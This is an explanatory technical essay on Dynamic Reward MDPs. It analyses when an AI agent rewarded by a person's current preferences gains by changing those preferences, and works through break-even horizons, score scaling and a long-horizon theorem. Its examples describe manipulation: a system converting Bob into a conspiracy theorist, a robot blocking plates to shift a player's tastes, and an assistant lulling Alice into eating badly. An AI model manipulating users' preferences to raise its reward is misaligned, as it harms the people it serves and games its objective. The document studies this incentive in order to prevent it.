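# When an agent rewarded by a person's current preferences does best by changing them

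## The question and the model used to answer it

Preference change is a problem for any system meant to give people what they want. Such a system succeeds when the world matches a person's preferences, and it can produce that match by changing either the world or the preferences. If the score measures only the match, a system that maximizes the score will use whichever method is easier.

The difficulty is familiar from preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that an action is good if and only if it maximizes overall preference satisfaction. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, observes that the standard form of the theory concentrates on altering the facts, and argues that in some cases it seems right to alter the preferences instead. In May 2007, a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians, "wouldn't it be much easier to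 change peoples' preferences than the universe?" Wei Dai applied the question to a superintelligent AI in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, which was online by January 2010. If the AI ranked each possible history of the world by adding up the utilities of everyone who exists in that history, it might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to please, or persuade existing people to be more satisfied with things as they are.

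In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists, among the field's open problems, how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, credit Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, along with later work, with the stronger claim that systems optimized in a straightforward way for users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In their example, a woman called Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

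Whether an agent will change a person's preferences to gain reward depends on the case. The agent may receive less reward while the preferences are changing, the new preferences may not last, and the agent may have too few steps left to benefit from them. The claim that it will change them therefore holds only in some models, and testing it requires a model in which preferences can change.

### Rewards that depend on the person's state

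The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ that gives a number for each such step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total

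$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which reward adds up.

A standard MDP has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues relax that assumption with the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, defined as the tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta}\rangle$. It adds $\Theta$, a set of preference states. A preference state $\theta$ is whatever in the person determines how they score the agent's actions now, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the state of the world, the person's preference state, or both.

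Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in another preference state. For example, a sober person can have a firm opinion about what others should do for them when they are drunk. The same step can therefore have several scores, and the DR-MDP by itself does not determine which one counts.

$\theta$ covers more than the word "preference" usually does, and Carroll and colleagues prefer the term "cognitive state". They define the person's reward function under $\theta$ as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique would output if run on the person's present evaluations. Existing techniques do not cleanly separate what someone values from what they believe, what mood they are in or whether they have just eaten, so all of these can end up in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues think that a person who declines breakfast because they have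 just had breakfast has probably not undergone a change of reward function, and that changed beliefs about the world should generally not count as one either. But their formalism does not settle whether such cases count, and they doubt that anyone can fully disentangle these factors in practice.

Because the definition is this broad, a result about "changing preferences" may not involve any change in values. For example, an agent that deceives someone into thinking a job is finished may count as having moved them to a preference state that is easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and abstract values. It reviews evidence that every layer changes, though values last longer than passing urges. A modeller can use the same equations whether $\theta$ represents a craving or a political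 outlook, but the numbers in the transition function should be very different.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The running example is a DR-MDP with one world state, two preference states and two actions. An AI system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he dislikes such content. Showing it to him puts him in an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist and wants more of it. Doing nothing returns him to the natural state or keeps him there. Each action always takes effect in one step.

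| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob in his influenced state | −100 | 100 |
| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

Carroll and colleagues give these four scores for a companion example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. They say the two examples are mathematically identical, and when they discuss Bob, they give the same −100 for the first act of influence and 100 for each later one.

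Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best under both reward functions, which the paper calls normative ambiguity. We can define an optimal policy only after choosing whose rewards to add up.

### Real-time reward

Real-time reward takes each step's score from the preference state the person is in at that step:

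$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It is also close to what some systems already optimize. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error, usually count a click or similar sign of engagement as the reward for a step, and the user's state of mind at that moment shapes whether they click. Carroll and colleagues argue that such systems implicitly maximize real-time reward. A chatbot would too, if users rated every reply as it arrived and training maximized the total rating over the whole conversation. The match is approximate because it assumes, among other things, that the system can infer a user's current state from their history.

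The score for step $t$ depends on $\theta_t$, the state before the action takes effect. When the system first shows Bob the content, natural Bob scores the step at −100, even though it converts him. The next showing earns 100. Influence is penalized in this example only because of this timing. If the formula used $\theta_{t+1}$ instead, the convert would score his own conversion at 100, and influence would beat inaction even over a single step.

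### What counts as influence

Bob's preferences might change without any help from the system, as everyone's do, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes a designated do-nothing action. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of preference states over an episode. Three definitions follow:

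- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under inaction, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.
- A policy $\pi$ influences the reward if it produces a different distribution, that is, if $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.
- An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

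Under these definitions, an agent influences a person if it keeps alive a taste the person would have outgrown when left alone. The agent doesn't have to aim at the change. The paper gives the example of an objective that rewards only randomness in the agent's behaviour. If random behaviour happens to shift the person's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though those preferences don't affect the score. Earlier definitions in the literature on agent incentives would call that a side effect. The broader definition is the cautious choice, and it means that "incentive" here describes what accompanies optimal behaviour, without implying a motive.

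The word "every" in the third definition also matters when optimal policies tie. Suppose that influenced Bob instead scores the content at 120, and that the system has two steps. Showing the content twice earns −100 + 120 = 20, and doing nothing twice earns 10 + 10 = 20. One optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and another leaves him alone, so there is no influence incentive under this definition. That should not reassure a designer much, because nothing in the objective steers training away from the policy that converts him.

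Under this definition, we can test for an incentive by comparing two numbers. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can reach, and let $V^{\text{nat}}$ be the highest that a policy can reach while leaving the natural reward evolution unchanged. Both maxima exist in a finite model with a finite horizon. There is an incentive exactly when $V^{\text{nat}} < V^*$, since the two values are equal if and only if some optimal policy leaves the natural reward evolution unchanged.

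The sequence in the paper's definitions stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, so read literally, it leaves out any change the last action causes. With a one-step horizon, nothing could then count as influence, but the paper discusses one-step influence in an example about clickbait. Extending the sequence to include $\theta_H$ fixes this.

The baseline itself is harder to repair because many real systems have no natural do-nothing action. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content have compared them with a feed in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations and with having no platform, and each choice gives a different measure of influence. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists and advise more caution where it is hard to specify. This problem doesn't affect Bob's case, because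 not showing him conspiracy content is a clear enough way of leaving him alone.

### Reduction to an ordinary decision process

Once real-time reward is the objective, the extra machinery can be folded away. Treat the pair $x = (s, \theta)$ as a single state, and define one reward function on pairs:

$$\tilde R\big((s,\theta),\, a,\, (s',\theta')\big) = R_\theta(s, a, s').$$

The DR-MDP's transition function gives the probabilities for the next pair from the current pair and the action alone, so the process on pairs is Markov. The new reward also depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. Every trajectory has the same total under $\tilde R$ as under $U_{\text{RT}}$, and each policy produces it with the same probability in both problems, so the two problems have the same optimal policies. This formulation treats the person's preferences as another feature of the environment.

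By standard theory, a model with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon has an optimal policy that involves no randomization (*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, 2026). The same text states that on an infinite horizon with discounting, and under suitable conditions, some optimal policy is also stationary, meaning that it does not depend on time. For that discounted case, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming as the classical ways to compute an optimal policy.

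For a finite horizon the computation works backwards from the end, a method called dynamic programming. Let $V_n(s, \theta)$ be the best expected real-time reward with $n$ steps left, and set $V_0 = 0$. Then

$$V_n(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s',\theta'} T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\,\big[R_\theta(s,a,s') + V_{n-1}(s',\theta')\big].$$

For Bob, with N for natural and I for influenced, this becomes a pair of equations:

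$$V_n(\text{N}) = \max\{\,10 + V_{n-1}(\text{N}),\; -100 + V_{n-1}(\text{I})\,\}$$

$$V_n(\text{I}) = \max\{\,-100 + V_{n-1}(\text{N}),\; 100 + V_{n-1}(\text{I})\,\}$$

In each maximum, the left-hand option is doing nothing and the right-hand option is showing the content. In the top line, the system can give up 110 now for a better position at the next step. Doing so increases its total reward when three or more steps remain.

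The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and the scores. In practice these are typically unknown, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and the agent has to learn a policy from experience. The equations then describe the policy that training would find if it succeeded completely. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether deployed recommender systems have learned strategies that change users' preferences.

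### What the reduction leaves open

The fact that real-time reward reduces to an ordinary MDP is no evidence that it is the right objective. The reduction puts the preferences in the state and uses a single reward function, but we chose whose preferences count when we set $\tilde R$ equal to $R_\theta$ for the current $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues prove that a similar reduction exists for any objective that assigns a number to a whole trajectory. The state records the entire history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the trajectory's value. Real-time reward needs less bookkeeping than that, but an objective that scored everything by Bob's initial preferences would also reduce to an ordinary MDP.

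Someone committed to real-time reward could answer that if the scores in Bob's table are correct, converting him is the best outcome, even if it seems wrong. That answer relies on two assumptions that philosophers and economists have long disputed: that a person's good over time is a sum of momentary amounts, and that 100 points from influenced Bob can be weighed against 100 points from natural Bob. One might defend the intuition against converting him by saying that natural Bob, if he really minded, would have scored his conversion far enough below −100 to outweigh all the later gains. But then influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

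Another example from the same paper challenges the second assumption more strongly. A person in an initial state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. As with Bob, influence leads to the influenced state and inaction leads back to the initial one. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, so their preferences don't conflict. Permanent inaction earns $5H$. Influencing at every step except the last earns $0 + 20(H-2) + 25 = 20H - 15$, which is larger for every horizon of two or more steps. Real-time reward thus favors a course of action that the person opposes in every state, because both actions score higher in the influenced state. The higher scores may be a reason to override the person's consistent preference if they measure something like wellbeing on a common scale, but not if the influenced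 state merely makes people score more generously. The DR-MDP has no information that distinguishes these two cases.

Diana's case shows the same limit. When she is tired, she does not want the trainer's nudges, but once she is energized, she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would accept the trainer nudging Diana off the sofa, though others would find it paternalistic. Her table of scores is the same as Bob's except for the labels, so any rule that uses only the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

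## Weighing the cost of a shift against its gain

Real-time reward creates an influence incentive when $V^*$, the most that any policy can earn, exceeds $V^{\text{nat}}$, the most that a policy can earn without influence. Both can be computed by dynamic programming. If the person would keep the same preferences when left alone, as natural Bob would, then running the backward recursion on only the actions that leave the person's preference state unchanged gives $V^{\text{nat}}$. Running it on all actions gives $V^*$.

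The best plan that leaves preferences alone often includes useful work, such as an assistant booking trains or answering questions, and the reward for that work belongs in $V^{\text{nat}}$. Comparing a shift with doing nothing, when the agent could have done such work, overstates the incentive to cause the shift.

### The break-even horizon

The simplest case is a shift that is certain to succeed and lasts. Suppose that the best plan without a shift earns the same reward $r$ at every step. The shift takes $k$ steps, and the agent earns $r - c$ at each of them. Once the person is in the new preference state, the agent earns $r + g$ at every remaining step. Here $c$ is the cost of influence, $k$ is its duration and $g$ is the gain from it. Take $c$ and $g$ to be positive, and $H$ to be at least $k$. The two totals are

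$$\text{no shift: } Hr \qquad\qquad \text{shift: } k(r-c) + (H-k)(r+g).$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $(H-k)g - kc$, so the shift pays when

$$(H-k)\,g > kc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad H > k\left(1 + \frac{c}{g}\right).$$

When the two sides are equal, the plans tie and there is no influence incentive. The threshold is proportional to $k$, so a shift that takes twice as long needs twice the horizon. The threshold depends on $c$ and $g$ only through their ratio, so multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change it.

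Each step the agent waits before starting the shift reduces the advantage by $g$, so a delay of $d$ steps leaves $(H-d-k)g - kc$. If the shift is worth making, the agent therefore gains most by starting immediately. The formula needs adjusting if the agent discounts later rewards, or if the shift might fail or wear off.

For Bob, $k = 1$. The first showing earns −100 instead of 10, so $c = 110$, and each later showing earns 100 instead of 10, so $g = 90$. The threshold is $1 + 110/90 \approx 2.2$, so influence earns more than inaction when $H \geq 3$. Comparing the totals gives the same result, since influence earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and inaction earns $10H$.

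Now suppose that Bob converts only after five showings in a row, and scores each at −100. (His preference state must then include how many he has seen, to keep the process Markov.) Influence yields $-500 + 100(H-5)$. The threshold rises to $5(1 + 110/90) \approx 11.1$, so the shift yields a net gain from $H = 12$.

| Steps | Doing nothing | Showing the content, one step to convert | Showing the content, five steps to convert |
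|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 11 | 110 | 900 | 100 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 | 200 |

A person's tastes may also change gradually, so that the shortfall varies from step to step. The total shortfall $C$ then replaces $kc$, and the condition becomes $H > k + C/g$. Suppose that Bob scores the five showings at −100, −60, −20, 20 and 60 as he warms to them. Compared with the 10 per step from inaction, the shortfalls are 110, 70, 30, −10 and −50, which add up to 150. The threshold is $5 + 150/90 \approx 6.7$, so the gradual conversion beats inaction from $H = 7$, five steps fewer than the abrupt one needs.

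A better harmless option, by contrast, makes influence less worthwhile. In the one-step conversion, suppose the system can also show natural Bob cooking videos, which he scores at 60 and which don't change his preferences. The cost of influence rises from 110 to 160, because the system gives up more while it converts him, and the gain falls from 90 to 40. Influence then yields more total reward only if $H$ is at least 6. If natural Bob scored the cooking videos at 100, influence would not yield more at any $H$.

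Carroll and colleagues also say in their main text that influencing Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step, but two tables in their appendix seem to contradict this. One lists Bob's case as an example of influence that is optimal at every horizon, but with a single step, the system earns −100 by showing the content and 10 by doing nothing. The other table treats $H$ as the number of steps the system looks ahead each time it chooses, and lists influence as optimal for Bob whenever $H$ is above 1. Defining $H$ this way doesn't explain the discrepancy, since a system that looks two steps ahead still compares 0 for showing the content with 20 for doing nothing. The same table lists influence as optimal for Diana only when $H$ is above 2, and her scores are identical to Bob's, so Bob's entry is probably a mistake.

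### What makes a preference state cheap

Let $m(\theta)$ be the highest reward per step that the agent can keep earning while the person stays in preference state $\theta$. For natural Bob it is 10, and for influenced Bob it is 100. The gain per step from a lasting shift is the difference between the two values of $m$, so the agent gains most by moving the person into a state where $m$ is high. How strongly the person feels about outcomes the agent can avoid doesn't affect this gain. Influenced Bob's −100 for being left alone never enters the total, because the system never leaves him alone. If influenced Bob scored everything at −100, the system could still convert Bob but would never gain by it. Carroll and colleagues use this case to illustrate influence that is possible but never optimal.

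One reason for a high $m$ is that the person's wants are easy to meet. The same paper has an example based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a human and a robot make soup. Each finished soup earns 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. Each onion delivered adds $\theta$ points and each plate delivered adds $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the human prefers handling onions. A human who only likes handling plates ($\theta = 0$) can therefore get 26 points per soup, and one who only likes handling onions ($\theta = 1$) can get 28.

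Doing a job makes the player like it more. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to turn a plate lover into an onion lover. It can do this by blocking the plates until the player gives up and fetches onions.

The paper gives no break-even horizon for this case, but we can calculate one from the formula under simple assumptions. Suppose that the pair makes one fewer soup because of the blocking, and that the player is a pure onion lover by the end of it. If one step is the time it takes to make a soup, then $k = 1$, $c = 26$ and $g = 2$, and the shift produces a net gain in any game with time for more than 14 soups. Reward rises after the shift because a soup needs more onions than plates, and the onion lover and the plate lover both give one point for each item of their favourite kind.

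The other reason $m$ can be high is that the person scores every action higher in that state. The clearest example is the person who scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the initial state, and at 25 and 20 in the influenced state. In both states this person wants only for the agent to do nothing, which is equally easy in each, yet influence is optimal from $H = 2$ onward.

Subtracting 20 from both scores in the influenced state doesn't change either self's ranking, since the person still prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But the second pair of scores is now 5 and 0, the same as the first. A plan with $n$ acts of influence therefore earns $5(H - n)$, so the best plan has none and the agent no longer has an incentive to influence the person.

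A smaller subtraction, of 15 points, would have been enough. If we take $d$ points off both scores in the influenced state, influencing until the last step and then stopping beats permanent inaction by $(15 - d)(H - 1)$ points, so any $d$ of 15 or more removes the incentive at every horizon. Subtracting the same number from the scores in both states would make no difference, because with a fixed horizon every plan loses it $H$ times. A number subtracted in only one state applies only to the steps the person spends there, and the agent controls how many steps that is.

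Carroll and colleagues consider whether the agent should change this person's preferences anyway, so that the person experiences higher reward, but they lean against it. The person's selves agree with each other, and the researchers think that if one state were better to live in, the reward functions should already reflect that. In their formalism, a self can express a wish to be changed only by scoring the influencing action highly, and neither self does.

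### Setting the scale for Bob

Bob's selves disagree about what the system should do, so his case looks less like an artefact of scoring. But the answer still depends on how each self's scores are scaled. The table below shows four ways to set the scores, all of which keep each self's ranking of the two actions.

| Scale | Natural Bob: nothing / content | Influenced Bob: nothing / content | Influence pays |
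|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 / −100 | −100 / 100 | from $H = 3$ |
| Inaction scores 0 for each self | 0 / −110 | 0 / 200 | from $H = 2$ |
| Each self's favourite action scores 0 | 0 / −110 | −200 / 0 | never |
| Each self's scores run from 0 to 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | never |

The first three rows keep the size of each self's preference the same, with natural Bob favouring inaction by 110 points and influenced Bob favouring the content by 200. They differ only in where they set each self's zero. One could defend any of these conventions. Setting inaction at zero measures what the system adds for each self, while setting the favourite action at zero measures how far each self is from getting what they want. In the last two rows, both selves score the same when satisfied, so a shift can't produce a gain if the agent can already satisfy the person as they are.

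### Whether evidence can fix the scale

Perhaps the right levels are a matter of fact, and a designer could find them by asking the person enough questions. Reward learning often relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks option $a$ over option $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

The person who scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 picks inaction with probability $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3%. With scores of 25 and 20 the probability is the same, because only the difference between the scores matters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes more generally that the Bradley–Terry model is invariant to shifts that depend only on the state. In that paper the state is a language model's prompt, but the same algebra applies to a preference state. If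 each self compares only the actions available in its own state, no number of comparisons can distinguish scores that create an incentive from those that don't.

An example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows how wrong inferred reward levels can be. An engine's owner can keep it or replace it. The true rewards for keeping and replacing are 1 and −0.5 at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, implies rewards of about 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gaps between keeping and replacing are still 1.5 and 0.7, but the best implied reward is higher at high mileage, while the best true reward is much higher at low mileage. The survey treats each mileage grade separately and doesn't plan over time. If the two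 grades were preference states, an agent that planned with the implied rewards could calculate a gain from moving the person to the state with the lower true reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related result for tasks that vary in length. Two reward functions that differ by a constant can produce identical preference data when people judge stretches of behaviour by their total reward, yet have different optimal policies because the agent affects how many times it collects the constant. Bob's episodes have a fixed length, but the system decides how many steps he spends in each state, which has the same effect.

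Richer questions reveal more about a person's reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to detect. It proves that noisy comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step, including its absolute level, if the rater compares stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single step against no steps. The result assumes unlimited data and relies heavily on the rater's mistakes following the exact statistical pattern in the model.

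Skalse and colleagues also discuss potential shaping, a way of adjusting rewards that never changes which policies are optimal. It assigns a number to each state, adds that number (discounted by one step) when the agent enters the state, and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Along any trajectory, these additions and subtractions cancel, apart from an amount that is the same for every policy. Unlike potential shaping, the extra 20 points in the influenced state can change which policy is optimal, because the agent collects them again at every step the person spends there and they are never subtracted.

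The proof that comparisons can determine the levels assumes that all the answers come from a single reward function. For Bob, someone still has to compare a step as his influenced self with a step as his natural self. Natural Bob and influenced Bob would give different answers, because each would judge by his own preferences. A designer who pooled their answers would have to choose how much weight to give each of them, and the evidence was supposed to settle that choice.

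Asking each self about gambles between whole trajectories doesn't help either, because its preferences stay the same if we multiply its totals by any positive number and add any constant. The preferences therefore fix neither the unit nor the zero of each self's scale. Halving influenced Bob's scores, to −50 and 50, raises the threshold from three steps to four. If we instead divide the original scores by ten, his favourite action is worth 10, the same as natural Bob's, and influence is never optimal.

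Choosing the unit means choosing how much each self counts. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes that choice explicit by proposing that a person whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of their different selves' utility functions. Carroll and colleagues think his framework makes significant progress but find it unclear how to choose the weights in practice when a plan has many steps. They trace the underlying assumption in economics to John Harsanyi, whose 1953 notion of welfare for people whose tastes vary also required comparing a person's judgements from before and after the change.

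### If the numbers are right, is the shift right?

A defender of real-time reward, who thinks that converting Bob is right if his scores are correct, can accept all of this and blame the measurements. The defender would say that either the person with scores of 5 and 0, then 25 and 20, is wrong to resist the second state, or someone recorded the scores incorrectly.

This defence is consistent, but it relies on strong assumptions about the scores. Carroll and colleagues accept for their own purposes that rewards add up over time, and all eight of the objectives they compare are built from such sums. They remain agnostic about whether scores from different selves are comparable. Even if they are, the defence works only if the technique that learned the scores is accurate enough to preserve the comparison. Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's scores as plausible results of asking him, in each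 state, to value every possible step. The 100 is therefore Bob's rating, and the defence also has to assume that this rating measures an amount of good.

Each of Bob's selves can also rate strategically, adjusting his scores to get the outcome he wants. Suppose the system has ten steps. With the original scores, influence earns $-100 + 900 = 800$, and inaction earns 100. Natural Bob would also score each of the nine later showings at −100, but real-time reward doesn't count those scores because he is in a different state by then. If he includes all ten objections in his score for the first step, that score becomes −1,000. Influence then earns $-1{,}000 + 900 = -100$, which is less than inaction earns, so the system leaves him alone.

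Carroll and colleagues point out that the contest never settles, because each Bob can respond to the other by changing his score. Influenced Bob needs only to raise his score for the content from 100 to 123. The total under influence is then $-1{,}000 + 9 \times 123 = 107$, which is more than 100. Natural Bob can lower his score to −1,008, which brings the total down to 99, but influenced Bob can then raise his to 124, which brings it back above 100.

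Honest selves would not do this, but a designer would have to know they were being honest. Natural Bob might give −1,000 because that is his sincere judgement of ten steps of a life he dreads, or because he wants to block the conversion, and the designer couldn't tell which from the number alone.

Limiting the scores, as a five-star scale does, would stop the escalation. The winner would then depend on which scores each self can exaggerate, not on how much either really minds. Let every score lie between $-M$ and $M$. If natural Bob can change only his score for the conversion, the lowest he can give it is $-M$, and influenced Bob can give $M$ at each of the other $H - 1$ steps. Influence then earns $(H-2)M$, which is more than the $10H$ from inaction at any horizon above two if $M$ is large enough. If natural Bob can also raise his score for being left alone to $M$, inaction earns $HM$,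 which is $2M$ more than influence at every horizon.

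## The theorem that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal

The break-even formula assumes that the agent earns one constant reward per step without the shift and another after it. Rewards are rarely constant when they also depend on the state of the world, because a good plan may pass through several states with different rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that covers such plans by comparing long-run average rewards. If the agent can earn a higher average after the shift than any it could earn without the shift, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

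### The statement

The theorem requires a finite model of the type the paper calls a 2-reward DR-MDP. The model has two preference states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and its transitions are deterministic. The person starts in $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and the world starts in $s_0$. The person moves to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only if the agent takes the influence action $a_\Delta$ in a world state $s_\Delta$ that the agent can reach, and the person never moves back.

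Let $U_h(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the total real-time reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in its first $h$ steps from $(s, \theta)$. The policy's long-run average reward, written $\bar r$, is the value that the reward per step approaches as the number of steps grows:

$$\frac{U_h(\pi, s, \theta)}{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \bar r(\pi, s, \theta) \quad \text{as } h \text{ grows without limit}.$$

Let $s'_\Delta$ be the world state that the influence action leads to, and let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ be the set of policies under which the person never leaves $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Theorem 1 states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

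$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon,$$

then real-time reward leads to an influence incentive once $H$ is large enough.

The theorem does not specify $\epsilon$, but the proof works only if $\epsilon$ is positive. Any positive gap is larger than some positive $\epsilon$, so the condition only requires the average after the switch to be strictly higher. The theorem also implicitly assumes that doing nothing is not the influence action. Otherwise the person might change when left alone, and a policy that reached $\theta_{\text{new}}$ could match the natural reward evolution.

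The two averages start from different states. The one with influence starts from $s'_\Delta$, so it reflects any lasting harm the agent does to the world before the switch. It leaves out the reward the agent gains or loses before then, which affects only how long the horizon has to be.

### An example with two places

Suppose an assistant plans each week for Mina, a retired woman who can stay in her house in town or in a cabin on the coast. One step is one week, the world state is her location, and she starts in town. She dislikes the thought of sailing, but a sailing course at the coast would permanently turn her into a keen sailor. The do-nothing action leaves her where she is.

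| Week | Mina's score before the course | Mina's score after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in town | 6 | 0 |
| Travelling to the coast | 9 | 0 |
| Staying at the coast | 2 | 8 |
| Travelling back to town | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the sailing course (coast only) | −10 | 8 |

Without the course, the assistant does best by keeping her in town, for an average weekly reward of 6. Keeping her at the coast averages 2, and sending her back and forth averages 4.5. After the course she is already at the coast, and the assistant can earn 8 every week by leaving her there. This is 2 more than the best average without the course, so the theorem's condition holds.

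### The proof

The policy $\pi$ in the condition may choose actions at random. The proof first replaces it with a deterministic policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well after the switch. It constructs $\pi'$ by moving probability onto the actions with higher value, breaking ties arbitrarily.

Next it builds a policy that reaches the switch as soon as possible. Let $k - 1$ be the smallest number of steps the agent needs to reach $s_\Delta$. The policy $\pi_k$ follows a shortest route there, takes the influence action at the $k$-th step, and copies $\pi'$ from then on. In Mina's case $k = 2$, so she travels to the coast in the first week, takes the course in the second and stays at the coast afterwards.

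The proof then has to show that the averages exist. There are only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ pairs of a world state and a preference state, so any path must return to an earlier pair within that many steps. If the policy always takes the same action in the same pair, and each action has only one result, the path then repeats forever, and the long-run average is the mean reward around the cycle. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (Tranos and Proutiere, 2021) uses the same fact to describe deterministic MDPs as graphs, in which each such policy leads to a cycle and has the cycle's mean reward as its long-run average.

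Lemma 1 in the paper shows that the first $k$ steps don't affect the average. Let $G_h$ be the total reward of $\pi_k$ over its first $h$ steps. Then

$$\frac{G_h}{h} = \frac{G_k}{h} + \frac{G_h - G_k}{h-k} \cdot \frac{h-k}{h}.$$

As $h$ grows, $G_k$ stays fixed, so the first term goes to 0 and the last factor goes to 1, leaving the average from step $k$ onward. The average of $\pi_k$ from the start is therefore at least as high as the average in the theorem's condition, and it exceeds the average of every policy in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ by more than $\epsilon$. For Mina, the total reward for the first two weeks is $9 - 10 = -1$ and the reward for each later week is 8, so the average over $h$ weeks is $8 - 17/h$, which approaches 8.

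A gap in averages becomes a gap in totals when multiplied by the number of steps. For each policy $\pi_i$ in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ there is some horizon $H_i$ beyond which

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_k) - U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_i) > \epsilon h > 0$$

at every horizon $h$. The value of $H_i$ may differ from one policy to the next. The proof argues that a finite model has only finitely many policies in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$, so one of the $H_i$ is the largest. Beyond that horizon $\pi_k$ beats all of them, none of them is optimal, and every optimal policy has to influence the person.

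### Policies that depend on the time

The arguments about cycles and about finitely many policies both work for fixed rules, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. But an optimal policy for a finite horizon may also depend on how many steps are left, as Carroll and colleagues note elsewhere in their appendix. They don't compare $\pi_k$ with such policies in the proof.

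Rules that can change from week to week can make a difference. Without the course, the best plan for Mina is to keep her in town until the last week and then send her to the coast, because she enjoys the journey and the episode ends before she has to live with the result. This earns $6(H-1) + 9 = 6H + 3$. No fixed rule can do this, because if it ever sends her to the coast, it does so in the first week.

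| Weeks | Always staying in town | Staying in town, then travelling in the last week | Travelling, taking the course, staying at the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 51 | 47 |
| 9 | 54 | 57 | 55 |
| 10 | 60 | 63 | 63 |
| 11 | 66 | 69 | 71 |

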